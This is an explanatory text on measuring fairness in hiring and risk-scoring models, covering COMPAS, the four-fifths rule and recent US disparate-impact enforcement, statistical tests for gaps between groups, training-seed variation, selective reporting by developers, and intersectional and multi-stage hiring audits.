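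The exception is a network that never invites an unqualified person. Its PPV would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, and its true positive rates could be equal as well. Even then, with true positive rates of 80%, 16.7% of the people rejected from Group A would be qualified, compared with 7.9% of those rejected from Group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration in the stricter sense, equal average scores across groups for truly positive people, and equal average scores across groups for truly negative people. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly.

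A short calculation shows why. Let *a* be the average score of truly positive people and *b* the average score of truly negative people, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Rearranging gives *b* = *p*(1 − *a* + *b*). One solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise *p* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*), and since the groups share the same *a* and *b*, *p* must also be the same in both groups.

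Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect. Their result doesn't depend on the method used to produce the scores, so it applies to human judges as well as neural networks.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between these measures concerns COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. It counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

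ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because its error rates differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had marked 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had marked 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Among defendants marked as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended, so the marking indicated roughly the same risk for both groups. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, argued that calibration was the right test and found that COMPAS passed it too.

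ProPublica found that 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had been marked as higher risk. Northpointe's figures imply that 37% of the Black defendants marked as higher risk did not reoffend. Both percentages can be correct because the two sides divided similar counts by different totals.

Chouldechova's equation shows how Northpointe's and ProPublica's results are consistent. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. ProPublica's figures give true positive rates of 72% for Black defendants and 52% for White defendants. With these rates and Northpointe's PPVs, the equation gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, which match ProPublica's results apart from rounding. If the PPVs and true positive rates had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times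 as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold too low. Chouldechova raised it, counting only scores above 7 as high risk, and still found a substantial imbalance.

The equation shows that Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance while keeping predictive parity, at least without a far more accurate tool. A judge or legislator can still reasonably object that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be in the higher-risk category.

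Both sides also relied on the same labels. "Reoffending" in such data usually means a new arrest, which is an imperfect record of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and it is impossible to tell how much from either side's percentages.

### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has traditionally relied on selection rates. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978.

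The 0.8 cut-off is only a rule of thumb. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count against the employer if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it involves only a few people.

The company's impact ratio of 0.66 fails the rule. To reach 0.8, the company would have to invite 160 members of Group B, 28 more than it does now. But a network with identical error rates for both groups would also fail, with a ratio of 0.76, and a network that made no errors would have an even lower ratio of 0.60. A low ratio is therefore a reason to examine how the employer selects people, but it doesn't by itself show that the selection is unfair.

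The law has a similar structure. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court held that this covers practices that are neutral in form but discriminatory in effect. Congress wrote that kind of claim, called disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, lays out the three steps of a case:

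1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the invented company, the second step would depend on whether the network's scores predict ability to do the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this is the right question to ask about any screening tool, including one that uses AI.

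The 1991 law also limits how an employer can close a gap. It forbids different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, so the company could not safely lower the threshold for Group B alone if the groups were racial.

### Enforcement since the 2025 executive order

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority. Several agencies have since gone further:

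- The Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025.
- The housing department proposed in January 2026 to rescind its own rules, as Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, describes.
- The Education Department dropped the standard for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
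- The federal personnel office, OPM, deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives the effective date as 31 July and expects little practical effect on private employers.
- The Federal Trade Commission has renounced such cases as well, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.

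The Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines unconstitutional in an opinion dated 9 June 2026. Its main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better on it. The opinion would presume that selection procedures are job-related and put more of the burden on the person suing. It still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, and it leaves age discrimination aside.

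Former EEOC leaders have disputed this reading of the law. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined, and that it leaves out how the majority reconciled the two parts of Title VII. The concern about incentives is valid, since an employer who watches only the impact ratio may well be tempted to adjust decisions by race. But the statute also lets employers defend a test as job-related instead.

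The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Guidelines remain in force until a final rule takes effect.

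Title VII would remain in force if the Guidelines were rescinded. National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and that employers would lose an officially recognised method of defending their tests. Some states and cities are also adding their own rules, including requirements for bias audits. An employer that stopped measuring selection rates would therefore still be exposed to claims, and would know less about its risk.

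The Supreme Court may change the law further. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that in October the justices took up a case about four selective schools in Maryland. Parents say that the district designed a race-neutral policy to admit fewer Asian American students. Lower courts dismissed the case because these students were not underrepresented relative to the applicant pool, although their share of admissions had fallen after the policy changed. The Court will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

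### Choosing a metric

The law may require reports of selection rates, but it rarely determines which gap between groups matters most. A good first step is to consider whom an error would harm. In hiring, a qualified applicant whom the network rejects loses a chance at a job, so gaps in the true positive rate deserve close attention. They also deserve close attention in a model that detects disease, because it can miss patients who are sick.

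For criminal sentencing the false positive rate matters more to the defendant. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and White defendants is:

(longest − shortest) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for White defendants)

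If defendants labeled high risk received sentences 12 months longer than those labeled low risk, then at ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. This gap could occur even if the risk scores satisfied predictive parity.

The same error can be harmless or even helpful under another policy. American federal courts use a different risk tool partly to decide who gets support to avoid reoffending. Someone wrongly marked as high risk may receive help they didn't need, while someone wrongly marked as low risk may miss help they needed. A checker who used the same metric as a study of sentencing would therefore be measuring the less harmful error.

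Errors can also hurt people other than the one being scored. A defendant wrongly marked as low risk may later harm someone, and Chouldechova cites estimates that such misses cost from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as false alarms. Such estimates can help an organisation set its threshold, but they don't determine how the remaining errors should be distributed across groups.

Calibration matters more when people read the score itself. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different things in two groups, people have a reason to treat equal scores differently by group. A doctor or judge who knows about the difference might start to correct for race informally, and one who doesn't will misjudge one of the groups.

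All of this assumes that the label is trustworthy. If it isn't, error rates, PPVs and calibration can be misleading too, as with the care-management algorithm that was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness. The impossibility results also depend on the label, because a biased label can make base rates look more or less similar than they are. When the label is doubtful, selection rates deserve more weight.

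An organisation should choose its main metric before calculating any, because if it calculates six, it can usually find one that makes its model look fair. It should then publish four counts for each group: qualified people invited, qualified people rejected, unqualified people invited and unqualified people rejected. Anyone who disagrees with the choice of metric can then calculate the others.

The invented company should probably prioritize the true positive rate, because every applicant takes the same skills test and wrongful rejection harms applicants most. The 5-point gap in that rate is then the main finding, though Group B's rate is based on only 120 qualified people.

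## Testing whether a gap is more than chance

The company's network invited 80% of qualified applicants in Group A and 75% in Group B. If it had invited six more of Group B's 120 qualified applicants, there would have been no gap. With a different batch of applicants, it might easily have done so. A significance test estimates how often a gap at least this large would appear by chance if the network's underlying invitation rate were the same for qualified applicants in both groups.

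Chance here means the luck of who happened to apply. The test treats the 1,400 applicants as a sample of everyone who might apply. Someone who only wants to know what happened to these 1,400 people doesn't need a test, because the table of counts shows that.

### The two-sample proportion test

The test begins with a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the true rates are equal. For selection rates, the best estimate of that shared rate combines both groups: p̂ = 632 / 1,400 = 45.1%. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance would then produce:

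SE = √[p̂ × (1 − p̂) × (1/1,000 + 1/400)] = 0.0294, or 2.94 percentage points

Dividing the observed gap by the standard error gives z = 17 / 2.94 = 5.8. If the null hypothesis were true, z would be at least this far from zero in about one in 130 million samples. This probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z below −1.96 or above 1.96.

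The same calculation works for the other gaps:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 | 132 of 400 | 17.0 | 5.8 | under 0.00000001 |
| True positive rate | 400 of 500 | 90 of 120 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 | 42 of 280 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| Positive predictive value | 400 of 500 | 90 of 132 | 11.8 | 2.9 | 0.004 |

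The gaps in the two error rates are equal, but their p-values differ, mainly because Group B has 280 unqualified applicants and only 120 qualified ones. The evidence is weakest for the gap in the true positive rate, which is probably the gap that matters most to applicants.

A p-value of 0.23 means that a network with no true gap would show a gap of at least 5 points, in either direction, in 23% of such samples. It does not mean there is a 23% chance that the network is fair.

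### Why "not significant" does not mean "no bias"

A confidence interval shows which true gaps are compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval for the true positive rate is:

5 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 120) = 5 ± 8.5

The interval runs from −3.5 to +13.5 points, so the data are consistent with the network slightly favouring qualified people in Group B, but also with it rejecting a third of them while rejecting a fifth of those in Group A. The interval for selection rates is 11.4 to 22.6 points, so the direction of that gap is clear.

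Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. If the true rates were 80% and 75%, a test with 500 qualified people in the first group and 120 in the second would find a significant gap only about 21% of the time.

To detect this gap with 80% power, a checker would need the following number of qualified people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

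The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Since 30% of Group B is qualified, the company would need about 3,600 Group B applicants, nine times as many as it has. Extra applicants from Group A would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise the power only to about 24%. With its current data, the company can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

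A checker should calculate the test's power before the audit, using the smallest gap that would matter. If the power is low, a non-significant result is almost no evidence of whether the network is fair.

A company that wants to show its gap is small needs a different test. It should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points in either direction, and check whether the whole interval lies inside it. The interval from −3.5 to +13.5 fails because its upper end is above +5. A small sample makes this test harder to pass, whereas it makes an ordinary significance test easier to pass.

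Rankings of models by fairness need similar caution. *A Comparative Benchmark of Fairness Metrics in Machine Learning* (Shahariar, 2025) compared nine kinds of classifier on data about reoffending and income, and found that differences in their fairness rankings were often not significant.

### When a trivial gap is significant

With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. Suppose a job site screens a million people from each of two groups and selects 50.0% of one and 49.8% of the other. Then z is 2.8 and the p-value is 0.005, although the impact ratio is 0.996.

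The four-fifths rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67. But if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. The evidence is stronger at the larger firm, though even there the p-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

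Both the size of a gap and the strength of the evidence therefore matter in American practice, which is why the Uniform Guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) refer to gaps that are "significant in both statistical and practical terms". Raghavan and Kim report that courts have generally preferred formal tests to the four-fifths rule, with cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%. Some courts also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

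### Exact tests for small counts

The z test relies on an approximation that breaks down when some of the counts are very small. Fisher's exact test avoids it by listing every possible outcome. At Raghavan and Kim's smaller firm, there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 people from 20. If sex made no difference, each would be equally likely:

| Men and women hired | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 252 |
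| 4 and 1 | 2,100 |
| 3 and 2 | 5,400 |
| 2 and 3 | 5,400 |
| 1 and 4 | 2,100 |
| 0 and 5 | 252 |

The p-value is the combined probability of all outcomes that are no more likely than the one observed. The firm hired three men and two women, and no outcome is more likely, so the p-value is 1. If it had hired four men and one woman, the p-value would have been 4,704 / 15,504 = 0.30. The result would have been significant only if all five hires had been the same sex, which gives a p-value of 0.03. At a firm this small, the test could easily miss even a manager's strong preference for men in a single round of hiring.

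### The bootstrap and permutation tests

Some metrics, such as the difference in AUROC between groups or the largest gap among six groups, have no simple formula for the standard error. For these, one can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data.

The bootstrap produces an interval for a metric by resampling the real applicants. The computer draws 1,000 members of Group A and 400 of Group B at random, putting each person back after each draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the metric and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the company's impact ratio of 0.66, the interval is about 0.56 to 0.77, which is entirely below 0.8.

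If some people have several records, the computer should draw people rather than individual records. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, did this when they tested speech recognition on 8,998 recordings from 6,048 speakers. Drawing speakers barely changed their intervals because few speakers had many recordings, but it could change them a lot in hospital data with dozens of scans per patient.

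The bootstrap is unreliable for very small groups. If a group has ten qualified people and the network invited all ten, every resample will have a true positive rate of 100%, and the interval will have no width.

A permutation test gives a p-value by shuffling the group labels. To test the gap in true positive rates, the computer randomly reassigns the labels "A" and "B" among the 620 qualified applicants, keeping 500 of one and 120 of the other, and measures the gap. It repeats this thousands of times. About a quarter of the shuffles produce a gap of 5 points or more, which is close to the z test's 23%. The shuffle must include only the people the metric covers, because including unqualified applicants would mix the difference in base rates into a test of error rates.

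### Testing many gaps at once

Someone who tests enough gaps will probably find a statistically significant one by chance. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that the checker reports. To keep that share to 5%, the checker follows these steps:

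1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, equal to its rank × 0.05 / the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no higher than its limit.
4. Report that gap and all the gaps ranked before it.

Suppose a checker tests ten gaps and gets these results:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
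| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.07 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the checker reports the first four gaps. These include the second gap, even though its p-value is slightly above its limit. Without a correction the checker would have reported five gaps, and with Bonferroni only one.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlated ones. It is an average over many audits, so any one list of four gaps could contain more false alarms than expected. The procedure suits a first search, where a false alarm leads only to some extra investigation. Bonferroni is safer if a single false accusation would do serious harm.

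### Monitoring a model in use

A company that checks its network every month has a similar problem. If it adds the new data to the old and tests at the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is about 19%, and rises with each further check.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that a checker can look at after every decision. It works like a gambler who bets that the network treats the groups differently. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each round uses the decisions on one new applicant from each group, with 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection:

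new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)]

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must fix before seeing the decisions. With λ = 0.2, wealth grows by 20% when the network invites only the applicant from Group A, shrinks by 20% when it invites only the applicant from Group B, and otherwise stays the same. If the selection rates are equal, the expected change is zero for any bet. By Ville's inequality, wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The checker can therefore raise an alarm when wealth reaches 20, however many times they have looked.

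At the company's selection rates, a constant bet of 0.2 would bring the wealth to 20 after about 125 pairs of applicants on average. In practice, an algorithm adjusts the bet using past results. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Even with the best constant bet, detecting the 5-point gap in the true positive rate would take more than 800 pairs of qualified applicants.

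Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation tests were occasionally faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. With a correction that halved the significance level for each new batch, they were usually slower than the betting method.

The method also works when the model or the applicants change over time, although it may miss a gap that appears only briefly. To ignore trivial gaps, a checker can set a tolerance, such as 2 points, and bet only on larger gaps. This requires one bet in each direction and an alarm level of 40 instead of 20.

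A checker who monitors several gaps at once, such as one for each of ten branches, can apply the Bonferroni correction and wait until one branch's wealth reaches 200. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) shows that combining the evidence can be faster. Multiplying the ten wealths together works well if many branches have a gap, because modest evidence from each adds up. If only one branch has a gap, losing bets on the others can cancel out its gains. The paper proposes a test that balances the two approaches. An alarm from combined evidence shows only that at least one branch has a gap, so the checker still has to find out which.

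### When retraining changes the gap

All these tests treat the trained network as fixed. But training involves randomness, usually controlled by a number called the seed, which can set the network's initial values and the order in which it processes the examples. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds may be equally accurate overall and still have different gaps between groups.

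Fixing the seed doesn't always solve this. Qian, Pham and colleagues (*Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, 2021) trained image classifiers with 27 techniques, 22 of which were meant to reduce bias. They ran each technique 16 times with the same data, settings and seed. The results still varied because graphics processors carry out many calculations in parallel and can add numbers in a different order each time, which causes tiny rounding differences that build up during training.

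In the most extreme case, the gap in selection rates between men and women ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points across the 16 runs. For some other techniques, it varied by less than 0.1 points. One network passed the four-fifths rule with an impact ratio of 0.82, while another from an identical run fell just short with a ratio that rounds to 0.80.

Variation between training runs can reverse a conclusion about whether a technique reduces bias. Qian and colleagues compared one run with a technique and one without it, and the technique appeared to reduce a measure of bias from 7.8% to 6.1%. Over 16 runs of each, the average was 8.7% with the technique and 7.4% without it. The researchers also reviewed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning and found that only 11 had used more than one training run.

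Recent work on speech recognition shows that random seeds can matter more than the limited size of the test set. Ginjala and colleagues adapted a speech model with 460 hours of recordings, using six seeds. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds, while the bootstrap interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six models' overall error rates differed by 0.04 points, so a developer who looked only at that test would have thought the models interchangeable.

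When the researchers increased the number of recordings in their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998, the bootstrap interval shrank to a ninth of its width, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. Using more training data, with greater variety, reduced the effect of the seed. With 460 hours of training data, the seed caused more variation than the amount of audio compression, a major design choice, in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, it did so in only 6.

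Some systems hardly vary from one seed to another. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a bias correction applied to the predictions of an early warning system. Across 20 seeds, the group metrics for gender and residency were identical, because the method used group sizes to select which group to adjust. Developers need to measure the variation in their own system, because a figure from another system could be badly wrong.

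### One network or a way of training networks

A checker testing a deployed network can ignore this variation between seeds, because applicants are affected only by that network, not by others the company might have trained. The checker still needs a large sample of applicants. If the company retrains the network every month, each new version needs its own test.

A claim about a training procedure, such as "our method reduces bias", needs several runs. Suppose the company trained five networks with different seeds, tested them on the same applicants, and found selection gaps of 12, 15, 16, 17 and 20 points. The average is 16 and the standard deviation is 2.9. With only five runs the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval for the procedure's average gap is:

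16 ± 2.78 × 2.9 / √5 = 16 ± 3.6

This interval covers only the variation from training, because all five networks processed the same applicants. The 7,000 decisions come from only five networks, so they don't count as 7,000 separate pieces of evidence about the procedure, and adding applicants would not make up for having too few runs.

The same power calculation gives the number of runs needed to compare two procedures. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that five seeds per procedure would be enough to detect a moderate difference in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups. For a similar measure for accents, they estimate 94, which they consider more than anyone will train. These figures are rough because they estimated the variation from only six runs.

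### Choosing the most favourable result

A developer who trains many networks can publish the fairness results of the best one. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. A developer can engage in discrimination-hacking without intending to deceive.

Black and colleagues trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to equalise selection rates between men and women, and repeated the training with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20 percentage points, about twice that of the others. But in one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that published only that result could present the type of model with the largest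 average gap as the fairest.

Chance alone can make a network's selection gap look much smaller than it is. Suppose the company trained ten networks that all had a true gap of 17 points, and tested each on a separate sample the size of its current one. The smallest of the ten measured gaps would be about 12.6 points on average.

Choosing the fairest of several networks is still sensible, since different seeds can produce networks whose gaps really differ. Black and colleagues support using this flexibility to reduce discrimination. The company just has to test the chosen network again on applicants whose data wasn't used to choose it, and publish that result instead of the first one.

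Developers can also be selective about what they measure. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how they can report only the metrics that a model passes, or add and remove protected attributes until the model appears fair. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not prevent this, because it limits false alarms, whereas these practices make a biased model look fair.

Committing to the tests in advance is the best protection. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their planned fairness tests and document every analysis they run. An auditor should ask how many networks, data splits and metrics the developer tried. If the developer can't answer, the auditor should repeat the tests on new data before relying on the published gap.

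## Finding bias that averages hide

A model can treat two groups very differently in different settings and still show no gap overall. Suppose a vendor's network screens people for two kinds of job, with 200 applicants from each group for each kind. (These applicants are separate from the invented company's 1,400.)

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
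| Warehouse jobs | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance jobs | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

The pooled rates are identical, but Group B's impact ratio in finance is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. The 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it gives a z of 4.1 for groups of this size. Group B's high selection rate for warehouse jobs doesn't help its members who want finance jobs.

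Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in neither job. Suppose the network selected 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their group. If 300 of Group A's 400 applicants applied for warehouse jobs and 300 of Group B's 400 applied for finance jobs, the pooled rates would be 50% for Group A and 30% for Group B. A checker should therefore calculate rates separately for each job.

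### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Real hiring data can show the same pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The games do not overtly reveal race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds.

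Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

The researchers then separately tested each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact when a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the many tests.

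| | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If the models had recommended Black applicants for those 82 positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have passed this stage. Grouping the positions by occupation was not enough to reveal the problem, since only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8 for Black and Asian applicants.

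The correction should keep false alarms, meaning positions with no gap at all, to about 5% of the flagged positions, or roughly four of the 82. Some of the others may have a real gap but a true ratio slightly above 0.8, and were flagged because their measured ratio fell below 0.8 by chance.

The study's main weakness is that about 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so the data may lack race for nearly everyone who applied to some companies. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people affected, and they are probably right, because they could not test positions with too little data. The percentages, however, could be too high or too low if the employers and applicants who supplied the information differ from the rest.

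The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether an employer could justify a gap. They did not see the final hiring decisions either, although they think employers very likely rejected people the model did not recommend. Other vendors' tools, such as résumé screeners, may behave differently.

### When the same people are rejected everywhere

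In the same data, rejections were concentrated on certain people, a pattern that comparisons between groups cannot detect. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, only about 3% of people would have received no recommendation. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a bad session could count against someone at several employers.

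Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment that sent invented résumés to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the firms had decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed their résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even unrelated screening tools would probably reject some of the same real applicants repeatedly.

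Applying to more positions would lower an applicant's risk of being rejected everywhere. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But the researchers estimate that people would have to apply to about 25 related positions to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### Gaps between the stages of hiring

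Overall hiring figures can also hide what happens at each stage. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Agency staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. The employer makes the final decision.

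Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. It corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.93. The shortlists were less even:

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
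| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gender gap also varied by age. It was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, where staff shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. The data included nobody over 55, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Selection rates can't reveal this kind of exclusion because they only cover people who entered the process. Alternatively, someone may have removed older people when preparing the dataset.

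The reassuring overall figure may be the least reliable one in the audit, because the agency does not systematically collect outcomes after it sends a shortlist to an employer. In the shortlisting data, gender is missing from 24% of records, and there is no information about qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare women with similarly qualified men. The audit is good evidence of unequal outcomes, but it doesn't show that the software caused them, because it could not separate the platform's rankings from the choices of staff.

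The five-year totals also hide a change over time. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the rates for both sexes fell from roughly 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's chances relative to men's also improved.

### Groups defined by two attributes

An intersectional group, such as older women, is defined by two or more attributes. Suppose half the qualified applicants in each of the invented company's groups are over 40. The table shows how many the network invited.

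| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 191 of 250 (76%) | 209 of 250 (84%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Group B | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Both groups | 245 of 310 (79%) | 245 of 310 (79%) | 490 of 620 (79%) |

The network invited 60% of the older qualified people in Group B and 81% of everyone else, a gap with a z of 3.8. Comparing only age groups would show no gap, and comparing only Group A with Group B would show the 5-point gap, which could easily be chance. Splitting a group usually makes gaps harder to detect because the samples shrink, but here it helps because the harm falls almost entirely on one part of Group B.

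Buolamwini and Gebru made such comparisons well known in 2018 with *Gender Shades*, a study of three commercial systems that guessed people's sex from photographs. The systems' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The versions tested are long out of date, but auditors still compare groups this way, including in New York's bias audits.

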